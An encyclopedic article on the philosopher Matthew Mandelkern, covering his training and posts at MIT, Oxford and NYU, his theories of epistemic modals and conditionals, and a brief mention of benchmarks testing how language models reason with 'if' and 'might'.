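# Matthew Mandelkern: His Career and His Work on Modals, Conditionals and Language Models

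## Training and career at MIT, Oxford and New York University

Matthew Mandelkern is a philosopher of language and an associate professor of philosophy at New York University (NYU). He works in formal semantics, which uses logic and set theory to describe what sentences mean and what follows from them. Most of his papers are about short words such as "if", "might", "must", "and", "or" and "the". His book *Bounded Meaning* (2024) presents a theory of how one part of a sentence affects the interpretation of another.

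Mandelkern's specialty bears on debates about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because semanticists have spent decades working out which inferences with "if" and "might" people accept, and those inferences can be used to test the models. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested twenty-nine models this way in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Philosophers of language have also long argued about what makes a name stand for a thing, and in a paper with Tal Linzen, Mandelkern applied one side of that argument to the words that models produce. Other groups now build tests in the same way. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, compared people with language models on a problem from formal semantics and concluded that such comparisons need benchmarks grounded in linguistic theory.

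Mandelkern spent two years at Deep Springs College and earned a BA from the University of Chicago in 2011 before going to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for his doctorate. Mandelkern's *curriculum vitae* (2023) dates the doctorate to June 2017 and lists minors in linguistics and mathematical logic. Robert Stalnaker and Kai von Fintel chaired the committee for his dissertation, "Coordination in Conversation", and the other members were Stephen Yablo, Irene Heim and Justin Khoo. Von Fintel and Heim are linguists, and the other three are philosophers. Their influence on Mandelkern is hard to explain without some technical notions, which a card game can introduce.

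### The basic notions

In a simple card game, the pack has only four cards: an ace, a king, a queen and a jack. The dealer gives one card to Ann and one to Bob and leaves the other two face down on the table. There are twelve possible deals. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, so it specifies the deal and everything else, including the weather and what Ann had for lunch. Only the deal matters for the game, so the worlds fall into twelve groups, one for each deal.

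The *context* is the information that the people in a conversation share. Semanticists model it as the set of worlds that nobody has yet ruled out. At the start, the players know only the pack and the rules, so the context contains worlds from all twelve groups. Then Bob turns over the jack, which leaves the three groups in which Ann has the ace, the king or the queen. Talking can also rule out worlds. If Bob had only said "I have the jack", and everyone had believed him, the same nine groups would have been ruled out.

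At this point it is reasonable to say "Ann might have an ace", because she has the ace in some of the remaining worlds. "Might" here concerns what is left open by some body of information, which makes it an *epistemic modal*. (The "must" in "Ann must pay her debts" concerns duty, so it is a different kind of modal.) Suppose the dealer now turns over the two spare cards, first the queen and then the ace. The players can now say "Ann must have the king", and they can no longer say that she might have the ace, even though her hand hasn't changed.

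A *conditional* is a sentence of the form "if p, then q". In the earlier card example, when the jack and the queen are face up and the last spare card is still hidden, every player can accept "If Ann doesn't have the ace, she has the king", even players with no idea which of the two she holds. It is much harder to say what makes a conditional *true*, as opposed to reasonable to accept, and philosophers have not settled the question.

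An inference is *valid* when its conclusion is true in every world in which its premises are true. From "If Ann has a queen, then Bob has a jack" and "Ann has a queen", it follows that Bob has a jack. But it is a fallacy to infer from the same conditional and "Bob has a jack" that Ann has a queen, since Bob can have a jack when Ann has no queen. Some philosophers use another standard, on which an inference is good if anyone who fully accepts the premises must also accept the conclusion. The choice of standard hardly matters for sentences about who holds which card, but the two can give different answers for sentences with "if" and "might". Much of Mandelkern's work is about such cases.

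### The teachers at MIT

The picture of a conversation as a shrinking set of worlds is largely Stalnaker's. On his account, speakers keep track of what they jointly take for granted, and to assert something is to propose that everyone discard the worlds where it is false. He is equally well known for a theory of conditionals he published in 1968. On that theory, "if p, q" is true when q holds in the world where p holds that is otherwise most like the actual one. If p is already true, that world is the actual one. Kocurek, Walsh and Weiss (2026), in *Stalnaker's Logical Problem of Conditionals is Unsolvable*, describe this theory as arguably the standard framework for work on conditionals.

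Mandelkern began by repairing Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals, which includes a relation that determines which worlds are within reach of a given world. In *The Case of the Missing 'If'* (2018), he argued that this relation, as stated, does not serve the purpose Stalnaker intended, and he proposed a minimal revision. He then combined Stalnaker's theory with his own account of "might" and "must" in *Talking about Worlds* (2018).

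Heim is one of the founders of dynamic semantics, the view that the meaning of a sentence is a rule for changing the context rather than a condition for being true. On this view, someone who hears "Bob has the jack and Ann might have the ace" first rules out the worlds where Bob lacks the jack, then checks "might" against the worlds that remain. The first half of the sentence thus changes the context for the second. Mandelkern agrees that the halves interact in roughly this way, but he rejects the dynamic explanation and offers his alternative in *Bounded Meaning*.

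Von Fintel has written on both modals and conditionals, often on how one sentence changes what a speaker can go on to say. "If Ann had bet, she would have won; but if she had bet and dropped her cards, she would have lost" sounds fine. When the two halves are reversed, the claim that she would have won if she had bet sounds wrong. Von Fintel's explanation is that the first conditional brings new possibilities into the conversation, which the second must then cover. This explanation is still disputed. Sennet and Fisher (2026) offer counterexamples to it and defend a rival in the tradition of David Lewis, on which the conditionals themselves don't change the context and general facts about good conversation explain the oddity.

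He has also worked on a puzzle about "must". Somebody who sees people coming in with wet umbrellas can say "It must be raining", but the same words are strange from somebody standing in the rain. "It must be raining" and "It is raining" both seem meant to tell the hearer that it is raining, so it is unclear why there are much tighter limits on the evidence a speaker can have when using "must". Mandelkern wrote about this contrast more than once, most fully in *What 'Must' Adds* (2019).

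### All Souls and NYU

In October 2017 Mandelkern moved to All Souls College, Oxford, as a Post-Doctoral Research Fellow. According to his CV, he held that post until November 2020 and his NYU appointment began in September 2020, so the two briefly overlapped. All Souls lists him as a "Quondam Fellow" (former fellow) since 2020.

Mandelkern spent much of his time in England on dynamic semantics. He organised a workshop on it at All Souls in 2018 and taught seminars on it at University College London in 2019, with four colleagues, and at Oxford in the autumn of 2020. Over the same years he developed his own alternative to it, which he had begun presenting in talks titled "Bounded Modality" by December 2016, while still a student. "Bounded Modality" appeared in *The Philosophical Review* in 2019. NYU funded a symposium on the manuscript of his book *Bounded Meaning* in 2022, and Oxford University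 Press published the book in 2024.

NYU hired Mandelkern as an assistant professor of philosophy with an affiliation in linguistics, and he still held that rank in May 2023. His homepage, which announces a seminar on ability for fall 2024, lists him as associate professor and director of undergraduate studies. NYU's *Faculty Information* gives the same rank.

"If P, then P!", a paper from this period, brought Mandelkern wider notice. It argues against a principle about nested conditionals that had seemed harmless. The editors of *The Philosopher's Annual*, who each year choose ten papers from all parts of philosophy after asking a panel of philosophers for nominations, included it in their selection from the literature of 2021. They counted it as one of that year's two major contributions on foundational questions in logic and the philosophy of language.

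His recent papers are on related subjects. If someone says that Ann has the ace or the king, hearers infer that she might have either card. In "Disjunction and Possibility" (2025, according to his PhilPeople profile), Mandelkern proposes that this inference is part of what "or" means. He and Cian Dorr, an NYU colleague with whom he had taught a seminar on conditionals, have also studied a variant of Stalnaker's theory that evaluates "if" at infinite sequences of worlds instead of single worlds. In *The Logic of Sequences* (2024), they showed that this change adds two axioms to Stalnaker's logic. They find one attractive and think the other is probably invalid. When they also allow longer sequences, which continue past the first infinity, they have to add only the attractive axiom, and they judge the resulting logic to be better.

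### Guessing, ability and experiments

Mandelkern ran experiments and co-wrote papers well before he wrote about language models. His CV of May 2023 lists 26 journal articles, half of them co-authored. His co-authors include linguists and psychologists, and several of the joint papers report experimental data.

In *Good Guesses*, Mandelkern and the philosopher Kevin Dorst argue that people who guess trade accuracy against informativeness, and that this explains patterns in guesses that more obvious theories miss. If someone asks where a colleague has gone on holiday, "somewhere on Earth" is certain to be right but useless, while the name of one hotel is informative but almost certainly wrong, so people say something like "Italy, I'd guess". Dorst and Mandelkern have applied the idea to the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. This must be wrong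 as a judgement of probability, because A is true whenever A and B are both true, but "A and B" can still be a sensible guess because it is more informative. The psychologist Katya Tentori and her collaborators have evidence for a different explanation. In their experiments the fallacy was common when the evidence supported B, even if B remained improbable, and the many theories that appeal to B's high probability have trouble explaining this. Dorst and Mandelkern addressed the challenge in 2024 with WooJin Chung and Salvador Mascarenhas.

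In *Assertion is Weak* (2022), Dorst and Mandelkern also argue that asserting something takes no more confidence than believing it, and that belief takes fairly little. Many philosophers hold instead that people should assert only what they know, or even only what they are certain of. For instance, someone with a lottery ticket sounds wrong saying flatly "my ticket won't win", however long the odds. Dorst and Mandelkern review the standard arguments for these stricter rules and find them unconvincing.

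His work on ability starts from a conflict between two ideas that most people would accept. Suppose a beginner throws a dart and hits the bullseye by luck. She did it, so it seems she was able to. But ability also seems to require control, which she lacked. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) introduces a new kind of evidence, people's judgments of how probable it is that someone is able to do something. The paper is a good example of how he turns to intuitions about a sentence's probability when intuitions about the sentence itself conflict.

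His experiment on "might" with the psychologist Jonathan Phillips is the clearest example of the method. Suppose Bob, who cannot see Ann's card, says "Ann might have an ace", while a spectator behind Ann can see that she has a king. A fair number of people are inclined to say that Bob said something false, even though nothing he knew ruled out an ace. Some philosophers have drawn the radical conclusion from such eavesdropping judgements that whether a "might" sentence is true depends on who is assessing it, so Bob's remark can be true for Bob and false for the spectator.

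In *Eavesdropping*, Phillips and Mandelkern (2020) repeated three of the main experiments behind this argument and added a condition in which the speaker says "I think that" before the claim. People judged "I think" claims much as they judged claims with "might" and "probably". This weakens the argument, because if Bob says "I think Ann has an ace", he is reporting an opinion he holds, and hardly anyone would say that the truth of his report varies with the audience. People who answer "false" are probably judging the claim that Ann has an ace and ignoring the "I think", "might" or "probably" attached to it. The radical view could still be correct, but its defenders need either to find better evidence or to accept that the truth of "I think" claims also varies with the audience.

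Mandelkern's other large experimental project concerns presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "Ann has stopped cheating" takes for granted that she used to cheat. "Ann used to cheat, and she has stopped" does not, because its first half states what its second half takes for granted. With Jérémy Zehr, Jacopo Romoli and Florian Schwarz, Mandelkern tested whether a later clause can also establish what an earlier one takes for granted, and found that with "and" it cannot. The title of their 2020 paper, "We've discovered that projection is asymmetric (and it is!)", is itself an example, since "discovered" takes for granted that projection is asymmetric and the words in brackets state this too late. The German Research Foundation has since supported work on these asymmetries with a grant of 445,547 euros, on which Mandelkern is a cooperation partner. The order matters a great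 deal for his own theory, in which hearers interpret the second half of an "and" sentence in light of the first but do not wait for the second half before interpreting the first.

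## Epistemic modals, dynamic semantics and the book Bounded Meaning

"It's raining and it might not be" sounds like a contradiction. Yet "it might not be raining" does not entail that it isn't raining, since people say it when they don't know. These observations conflict in classical logic. If "it's raining" and "it might not be raining" can never be true together, then "it's raining" is false whenever "it might not be raining" is true, so "it might not be raining" entails that it isn't.

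An obvious response is to deny that the first sentence is a contradiction. "It's raining and I don't know it" also sounds strange, but only because nobody can know both halves at once, and it can easily be true. On the standard theory of modals, which the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed, the "might" sentence should be strange for much the same reason. Her theory says that "It might not be raining" is true if the relevant information leaves open some world without rain, which means roughly "for all we know, it isn't raining".

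The two sentences behave differently inside larger ones. As the philosopher Seth Yalcin pointed out in 2007, "Suppose it's raining and I don't know it" is a good request, while "Suppose it's raining and it might not be" is baffling. The word "suppose" can't fully explain this contrast, because Mandelkern showed in *Bounded Modality* (2018, in print 2019) that it also appears with "or". Someone waiting for a verdict can say "Either I'm going to win and don't know it, or I'm going to lose and don't know it", but it makes no sense to say "Either I might win but I won't, or I might lose but I won't". A speaker who asserts an "or" sentence isn't committed to either half, so if each half were merely unassertable, the whole sentence should be fine.

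Mandelkern concluded that these sentences are contradictions after all. He calls them *Wittgenstein sentences* because Wittgenstein briefly discussed one, and the name covers both orders, "p and might not p" and "might not p and p". His evidence is informal (his own judgements and those of people he asked), but he reports that everyone he asked heard a very strong contrast in the "or" cases.

### Sentences as updates

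Dynamic semantics, which treats sentences as rules for changing the context, gives up the classical "and". Write c[p] for the context that results from updating c with p. Four rules are enough for the rain sentences:

- A plain sentence such as "it's raining" keeps the worlds in c where it is true and discards the rest.
- "Not p" discards exactly the worlds that p would have kept.
- "p and q" updates with p first and then updates the result with q, so c[p and q] = c[p][q].
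- "Might p" is a test. If c[p] contains at least one world, the context stays as it was. If c[p] is empty, the context becomes empty.

An empty context leaves nothing open, so a sentence that empties every context is this theory's version of a contradiction.

In a context with just two worlds, Rain and Dry, updating with the first half of "It's raining and it might not be" leaves {Rain}. The second half tests whether {Rain} contains a dry world. It doesn't, so the context becomes empty. The same happens from any other starting context, so the sentence is a contradiction. It still doesn't follow that "it might not be raining" entails "it isn't raining", because on its own "it might not be raining" is tested against the full context {Rain, Dry}, passes, and removes nothing.

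In the reverse order, "It might not be raining and it is", the test comes first and succeeds. Then "it is raining" removes Dry, leaving {Rain}. So the rules make one order a contradiction and the other consistent, although the two orders sound about equally bad.

Some dynamic semanticists have defended the difference by pointing to separate assertions. A speaker who says "It might be raining outside", looks through the window and then says "It isn't raining outside" has learned something. If she says the two sentences in the other order, she seems to have changed her mind. Mandelkern (2025), in *Dynamic semantics for epistemic modality*, accepts this contrast but denies that it bears on the meaning of "and". Everybody agrees that the context changes between assertions, so evidence about whether it also changes within a sentence, in a way that makes order matter, has to come from single sentences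 that contain both claims.

Dynamic semanticists have a second standard, *coherence*, which helps with some of these. A sentence is coherent if some non-empty context already accepts it, so that updating changes nothing. Neither order of the rain sentence is coherent, which can explain why both sound bad on their own and after "suppose". But coherence doesn't help with "It could be that it might not be raining but it is". "Could" here works like "might", so it tests whether the rest of the sentence leaves any worlds. In the two-world context the rest leaves {Rain}, so the test succeeds. The rules therefore allow this sentence, even though it is as hard to understand as any of the others.

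Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne's rival pragmatic account has a similar problem with order. They keep Kratzer's theory and propose that hearers tend to interpret "might" in light of whatever has just become salient. If so, "it's raining" should affect a later "might" much more than an earlier one.

Treating "must" as a test for certainty also raises a difficulty, because the test empties any context that doesn't already settle the matter. Suppose a trusted friend says "It must be raining" to people whose context is {Rain, Dry}. They would normally conclude that it is raining, but the rule leaves them with an empty context. Defenders can add an account of how people adjust the context before they apply the rule, though Mandelkern thinks nobody has yet worked one out in a fully satisfying way.

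### A contradiction that survives

Mandelkern's logical objection uses the order of conjuncts that the rules allow. Let F be "It might not be raining and it is raining". Updating {Rain, Dry} with F leaves {Rain}, as before. Now take "F and not F". Its first half leaves {Rain}. Updating {Rain} with "not F" then removes only the worlds that F would keep. F would keep none, because {Rain} contains no dry world and the test in F fails. The rain world therefore survives the update with "F and not F", even though that sentence has the form of a contradiction.

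*Dynamic non-classicality* (Mandelkern 2019) gives this calculation for "might p and not p", and a later version of the paper credits Johan van Benthem with noticing the failure of non-contradiction in 1996. Non-contradiction fails because updating with F twice has a different effect from updating once, and the law of excluded middle fails for the same reason. "Either not F, or not not F" should be trivially true, but under the usual dynamic rule for "or" it removes the rain world from {Rain, Dry}, so anyone who accepted it would learn that it isn't raining.

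F is a peculiar sentence, and a defender might not care much what happens to it. So Mandelkern offers one with nothing wrong with it, which amounts to "Paul might be sick, and so might Mark, but one of them is well". If this is G, then "G, and it's not the case that G" is long-winded but plainly contradictory, and the dynamic rules make it consistent. (His English example for excluded middle is less successful. It has the form "Either G or not G", which these rules do make trivial. To get the failure, the negated half has to come first.)

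He considers several repairs. One is to judge contradictions by coherence, since "p and not p" is never coherent. But "might (p and not p)" is sometimes coherent, and excluded middle still fails. Another is to ban every sentence whose second update differs from its first, but this would ban G, which is good English. A third is to replace successive update with a rule that applies each half of an "and" sentence to the original context and keeps the worlds that remain after both. That restores non-contradiction, but it makes "It's raining and it might not be" consistent again, and explaining why that sentence sounds contradictory was much of the reason for adopting dynamic semantics.

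In *Context, Consistency, and Non-Contradiction*, the philosopher Patrick Skeels defends dynamic semantics' violation of the law of non-contradiction. He starts from an observation by David Kaplan, whose work on words like "I" and "now" shaped the classical treatment of context. If the context could change halfway through an argument, even "P, therefore P" might fail, because P might become false while someone was still saying it. Kaplan therefore proposed evaluating whole arguments at one fixed context. Skeels regards this as an idealisation, like a frictionless plane, and thinks a theory that drops it should expect "P and not P" to be consistent when the first P changes the context for the second. He proves that dynamic semantics violates the law only for sentences whose second update differs from their first. Sentences of the form "P and not P" that contain no modal, such as "San Francisco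 is in California and San Francisco is not in California", are still contradictions.

The proof makes the failure look much less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that English works this way. Skeels concedes that the crucial sentences are "palpably" odd and that no example will persuade an opponent. He thinks they are barely assertible rather than contradictory, like "Adam might be at the door and he isn't", which he thinks one could just about say on finding an unexpected visitor. He has some evidence that order matters. In data that Joshua Knobe and Yalcin gathered in 2014, people found "might p and not p" bad, but substantially less bad than "not p and might p". This is some evidence against Mandelkern's claim that order makes no difference, at least for sentences on their own. It is less clear that the data help Skeels with G, where people would have to hear a contradiction as merely strained.

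By 2025 Mandelkern thought the classic system had few defenders left, although several philosophers were working on close relatives of it.

### Bounds

In *Bounded Meaning*, Mandelkern argues that dynamic semanticists are right that local information affects interpretation but wrong about where it belongs in the theory. Local information is what is available to one part of a sentence, given the context and the rest of the sentence. Dynamic semanticists build its influence into the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", which he argues results in a worse logic. Mandelkern keeps the truth-conditions of these words classical and adds a separate requirement, a *bound*, on how hearers may interpret a context-sensitive word. Similarly, the gender of the pronoun "she" limits whom a hearer can take it to refer to, but once the hearer has settled on someone, "she is tall" is true or false in the ordinary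 way.

With "might", what the hearer has to settle is a body of information. Let f be a function that assigns to each world the set of worlds left open there, and let κ be the local context. Mandelkern gives "might p" two clauses:

- **Bound:** for every world v, all the worlds in f(v) belong to κ.
- **Truth-condition:** "might p" is true at w if p is true in at least one of the worlds in f(w).

The second clause is a simplified form of Kratzer's theory. If f breaks the bound, the sentence is undefined, so hearers have to interpret it with some other f.

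Mandelkern uses a method from the linguist Philippe Schlenker to find the local context. The local context of an expression is the strongest information that one could add there without risk of changing the truth value of the whole sentence. In "... and it's raining", one could always add "it's raining" to whatever fills the gap, since the second half already supplies that information. So the local context for each half of an "and" sentence is the original context plus the information in the other half.

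When "It might not be raining" stands on its own in the earlier context {Rain, Dry}, its local context is the whole context. If f assigns {Rain, Dry} to both worlds, as it would if nobody knew the weather, the bound holds and the sentence is true at both worlds, including Rain. So "it might not be raining" is consistent with "it's raining", which blocks the bad entailment.

In "It's raining and it might not be", the local context for "might" is {Rain}. The old f now breaks the bound because it reaches Dry. Any f that respects the bound reaches only Rain or nothing at all, so "it might not be" is false, and the whole sentence is false at both worlds. In "It might not be raining and it is", "might" comes first, but its local context is again {Rain}, because the information in the other half is still added to the original context. Both orders are therefore false wherever they are defined. An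 "or" sentence made of two such contradictions is also false. "Know" has no bound of this kind, so the matching sentence about not knowing the verdict is unaffected.

In *Modals and conditionals*, Mandelkern states a slightly weaker bound, which requires only that worlds in the local context reach no worlds outside it. Wittgenstein sentences are then never true at a world in the context, though they needn't be false at every world.

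"F and not F" can no longer be true, because "and" and "not" have their classical truth-conditions. More generally, every classically valid inference preserves truth as long as the premises and the conclusion are all defined. But a conclusion can be undefined even when the premises are true. At Rain, under the first f, "it's raining" and "it might not be raining" are both true, but their conjunction is undefined. Mandelkern accepts that two true sentences don't always form a true conjunction. Putting two sentences together can change how people interpret them, and he thinks this is why the conjunction is contradictory even though its halves are compatible.

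### Difficulties and extensions

The theory requires local information to flow in both directions. For presupposition with "and", however, Mandelkern's experiments found only a flow from left to right. These claims are compatible because they concern different phenomena, but together they undermine the hope of a single account of local context. Mandelkern calls the question "especially pressing" but doesn't answer it there. Nor does he explain why epistemic modals should have bounds.

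Some sentences are also better than the theory predicts. In an example from Kratzer and Jonathan Phillips, an instructor whose students confuse sparrows with finches says that they hesitate over any bird that "isn't a sparrow, but might be". By the bounded theory this should be as bad as "a bird that isn't a sparrow and is a sparrow", but it's clearly better. Mandelkern suggests that hearers may supply a silent "for all the students know", or that the bound is only a strong default. Either would explain the example, but hearers should then be able to make sense of "Suppose it's raining and it might not be" in the same way, and he admits that it is unclear why they usually can't. A smaller problem is that the theory makes "It's raining or it might be raining" equivalent to "It's raining", because the "might" in the second half can only range over worlds where it isn't raining. He is unsure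 how serious this is, since people rarely say such things except to correct themselves.

Other philosophers have taken up the idea. Kendrick (2024), in *Local Information in Discourse*, accepts that local contexts bound epistemic modals and uses this to explain why "must" is weaker than the necessity operator of epistemic logic. Santorio, in *Bounds for metaphysical modality*, extends Mandelkern's account to the modals in claims about how things could have gone. Santorio argues from puzzles about how "would" and "might" interact that these modals don't obey classical logic, even though the consistency of "Al is tall and he might not have been" suggests that they do.

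Mandelkern himself has applied bounds to pronouns in the paper "Witnesses", which his PhilPeople profile dates to 2022. In "There is a cat in the tower, and he is sulking", "he" seems to depend on "a cat". But if the first half means only that the tower contains at least one cat, it doesn't pick out a cat for "he" to refer to. Dynamic semanticists answer that "a cat" changes the context by introducing something for later pronouns to pick up. Mandelkern keeps that classical meaning for the first half and adds a bound requiring that, if the tower contains a cat, the variable that "a cat" shares with "he" must stand for such a cat, a *witness* to the truth of the sentence. A matching bound on "he" requires the local information to establish what its variable stands for. The bounds thus link the two words, and the logic stays classical. Here the order does matter, since "He is sulking, and there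 is a cat in the tower" doesn't link the words in the same way.

### A logic without distribution

Mandelkern has developed a quite different solution with the logician Wesley Holliday. *The Orthologic of Epistemic Modals* (Holliday and Mandelkern 2022) treats "It's raining and it might not be" as an outright contradiction, without using bounds, and changes the logic so that the bad entailment doesn't follow. The first law it has to give up is *pseudocomplementation*, the step from "A and B can't both be true" to "B entails not A", which caused the original problem.

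They also give up distributivity, the law that "A, and either B or C" is equivalent to "either A and B, or A and C". If nobody has heard the result of a contest, "Sue might be the winner and might not be, and she either is or isn't" is a wordy way to admit ignorance. But "Either Sue is the winner and she might not be, or she isn't the winner and she might be" is incoherent, even though the first sentence entails it by distributivity.

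Disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not B" to A, also fails. Suppose a dog is missing. Either it is inside or it must be outside, and it's not the case that it must be outside. It doesn't follow that the dog is inside. The fourth law to fail is orthomodularity, which holds even in quantum logic, where distributivity fails. Non-contradiction, excluded middle and De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not", still hold.

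Instead of complete worlds, the semantics uses partial *possibilities*, some of which are compatible with one another. A sentence "not p" is true at a possibility if p is true at none of the possibilities compatible with it. A small model shows how this works. Put five possibilities in a row, each compatible with itself and its immediate neighbours. Let "it's raining" be true at the first two and "it must be raining" at the first only, and treat "it isn't raining" in the same way from the other end. If "might p" means "not must not p", the result is:

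| Possibility | What is true there |
|---|---|
| 1 | It must be raining; it's raining; it might be raining |
| 2 | It's raining; it might be raining |
| 3 | It might be raining; it might not be raining |
| 4 | It isn't raining; it might not be raining |
| 5 | It must not be raining; it isn't raining; it might not be raining |

"It's raining" and "it might not be raining" are never true at the same possibility, so their conjunction is a contradiction in either order. But "it might not be raining" doesn't entail "it isn't raining", because at possibility 3 the first is true and the second is not. "Either it's raining or it isn't" is true at possibility 3 even though neither half is. This is because "A or B" is defined as "not (not A and not B)", and in this case no possibility makes both "not A" and "not B" true. This is how excluded middle holds while distributivity fails.

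One clear advantage of the orthologic over bounds is that the conjunction of two true sentences is always true. But the logic is weaker because it lacks distributivity, which people rely on all the time when they reason by cases. Holliday and Mandelkern limit this problem by keeping the logic fully classical for sentences with the same number of layers of "might" and "must", so classical reasoning can fail only in arguments that mix sentences with different numbers of layers. They also have to rework probability theory, which normally assumes classical logic.

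The two theories also differ on whether "it might not be raining" can be true when it is raining but the people indoors don't know it. It can be on the bounded theory, but on the orthologic it can't be true together with "it's raining". Mandelkern notes that many speakers judge that both sentences can be true in one situation, and that Knobe and Yalcin have experimental evidence for this, although others report the opposite judgement. If those results hold up, they support the bounded theory.

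## Conditionals, and a test of how language models reason with them

In elementary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false or q is true. This *material conditional* is convenient for proofs but a poor model of the English "if". *If P, Then P!* (Mandelkern 2021) gives the example of an animal named Patch. "It's not the case that, if Patch is a rabbit, she is a rodent" is true whatever Patch is, because rabbits aren't rodents. But a material conditional is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. If the English "if" worked this way, the sentence would entail that Patch is a rabbit, and we could infer her species just from the fact that rabbits aren't rodents.

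Almost everyone who works on conditionals rejects the material analysis, but they disagree about what should replace it. Mandelkern starts from Stalnaker's theory, on which "if p, q" is true when q holds in the closest (most similar) world where p holds. One of his reasons comes from the probabilities people give to conditionals. Suppose Mark has a fair coin and may have flipped it. "If Mark flipped the coin, it landed heads" and "If Mark flipped the coin, it might have landed tails" seem to contradict each other, and on the main rival approach, which goes back to Lewis and Kratzer, exactly one of them is true. But Mandelkern points out in *Talking about Worlds* that most people give the first a probability of about 50% and the second a probability close to 100%. If exactly one were true, the two probabilities would have to add up to 100%.

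### Identity against Import-Export

"If P, then P!" is about a conflict between two principles that both look harmless:

- *Identity:* every sentence of the form "if p, then p" is a logical truth.
- *Import-Export:* "if p, then if q, r" is always equivalent to "if p and q, then r".

Many philosophers keep Import-Export mainly because the two forms seem to mean the same. "If the coin is flipped, then if it lands heads, we will win" is hard to tell apart from "If the coin is flipped and it lands heads, we will win". A more general argument starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's suggestion that we decide whether to believe "if p, q" by hypothetically adding p to our beliefs and seeing whether we then believe q. Someone who adds p and then q seems to end up with the same beliefs as someone who adds both at once.

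Stalnaker's theory doesn't make the two forms equivalent. For "if p, then if q, r", it selects the closest p-world and then the q-world closest to that one, and p may be false in this second world. A theory that validates Import-Export therefore needs some record of the earlier if-clauses. The philosopher Vann McGee proposed such a theory in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens* (1985). His theory adds each if-clause to a list of hypotheses, and the rest of the sentence is true if it holds in the closest world that satisfies the whole list.

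The list causes trouble when p itself contains a conditional. Let p be "the match lit, but it wouldn't have lit if it had been wet". "If p, then p" is then a long-winded sentence, but surely a true one. McGee's theory makes it false:

1. The first p joins the list, so every world that satisfies the list is now one where the match lit.
2. The second p contains the conditional "it would have lit if it had been wet", so "the match was wet" joins the list too.
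3. The match still lit in every world that satisfies the longer list. The conditional therefore counts as true.
4. The second p denies this conditional, so the second p is false, and "if p, then p" is false with it.

In effect, p means something different the second time because the list has grown. Mandelkern found the same failure in every theory he knew that validates Import-Export, except the material conditional.

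He then proved that this is no accident. Besides the two principles, his proof needs two assumptions that hardly anyone disputes. The first is that, given Identity, "if p, then q" is a logical truth whenever p entails q. The second, *Ad Falsum*, says that if "if p, q" and "if p, not q" are both true, then p is false. For instance, someone who learns that Pete won if he called, and also that he lost if he called, can conclude that he didn't call. The proof can take this short form:

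1. Let N be "q, but it's not the case that if p, q". N entails its own second half, so "if N, then it's not the case that if p, q" is a logical truth.
2. By Import-Export, "if N, then if p, q" is equivalent to "if N and p, then q". This is also a logical truth, because N entails q.
3. By Ad Falsum, N is false. So "if p, q" is true whenever q is true.
4. The same steps, starting from "p is false or q is true, but it's not the case that if p, q", show that "if p, q" is also true whenever p is false.
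5. That leaves the case where p is true and q is false. By step 3, "if p, not q" is then true. If "if p, q" were true as well, Ad Falsum would make p false, and it isn't. So "if p, q" is false.

This is the truth table of the material conditional. Anyone who accepts both principles, these assumptions and classical logic must therefore accept the material conditional analysis, which the Patch example refutes. Mandelkern keeps Identity and rejects Import-Export.

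A. J. Dale and Allan Gibbard had reached the same result decades earlier, but they used *modus ponens*, the rule that q follows from "if p, q" and p. Defenders of Import-Export could reply by restricting modus ponens, and McGee had given them independent reasons to do so. That reply doesn't work against Mandelkern's proof, which uses the weaker principle Ad Falsum, to which he knows of no counterexample. A better reply is to limit Import-Export to if-clauses that contain no conditionals. Mandelkern thinks this limit lacks motivation, because people do put conditionals inside if-clauses and understand the result. He proposed another limited version himself in *Import-Export and ‘And’*, where he argued that the full principle also clashes with the classical meaning of "and".

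There is also direct evidence against Import-Export, but only from subjunctive conditionals, the kind with "would". "If the match had lit, it would have lit if it had been wet" could easily be false, while "If the match had lit and it had been wet, it would have lit" is trivially true. But the indicative "If the match lit, then it lit if it was wet" sounds just as trivial as "If the match lit and it was wet, then it lit".

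Mandelkern explains this with a bound, like the one he uses for "might". An indicative "if" can pick out only worlds that the local information leaves open. In "then it lit if it was wet", the local information includes the fact that the match lit, so the only available worlds where the match was wet are ones where it lit. Subjunctive "if" has no such bound. Import-Export is therefore invalid for both kinds of conditional, but a speaker who respects the bound can't fully accept one of the indicative sentences without accepting the other. People who are unsure tend to give the two indicatives the same probability, which Mandelkern lists as something he still has to explain.

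### McGee's challenge to modus ponens

McGee's best-known example concerns the American election of 1980, but a basketball version makes the numbers easier to follow. Suppose three teams can still win the championship. The Lakers have a 75% chance, the Warriors 20% and the Celtics 5%. Now consider this argument:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| If the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. | 100% |
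| The Warriors won't win. | 80% |
| So, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. | 20% |

The first premise is certain because there are only three teams. The conclusion has a probability of 20% because the Lakers don't win in 25 cases out of 100, and the Celtics win in only 5 of those 25. A valid argument can't have these probabilities, because its conclusion would be true whenever both premises are, and so would be at least 80% likely.

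McGee concluded that modus ponens is safe for simple conditionals but fails when the "then" part is itself a conditional. He thought logicians had generalised too quickly from simple cases. Stalnaker's theory, which validates modus ponens, has to deny that the first premise is certain, because the closest world where the Warriors don't win may be one where the Lakers do. Starting from that world, the closest one where the Lakers don't win may be one where the Warriors do. But the premise sounds certain. Lo Guercio and Rubin (2024), in *Revisiting McGee’s Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, instead defend the rule by arguing that two features of how people use and understand such sentences distort the intuitions, and that neither has anything to do with validity.

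On another defence, modus ponens can fail to preserve truth but does preserve full acceptance. In the example, nobody fully accepts that the Warriors won't win, because they still have a 20% chance. If the league disqualified them, only the Lakers and Celtics would be left, and everyone would have to accept that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will.

In *A counterexample to modus ponenses*, Mandelkern (2020) argues that this defence works for indicatives but not for subjunctives. In one of his cases, somebody has killed a Baroness with a blunt weapon, leaving mud and cut grass at the scene, and the suspects are the gardener and the plumber. The detective is certain that if the gardener had done it, then if the killer had used a wrench, the scene would have looked exactly as it does. The gardener then credibly confesses, and the detective fully accepts that the gardener did it. But she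 needn't accept that if the killer had used a wrench, the scene would have looked exactly as it does. Gardeners are more likely to use shovels, so if the weapon had been a wrench, the killer would probably have been the plumber, who would have left grease instead of grass.

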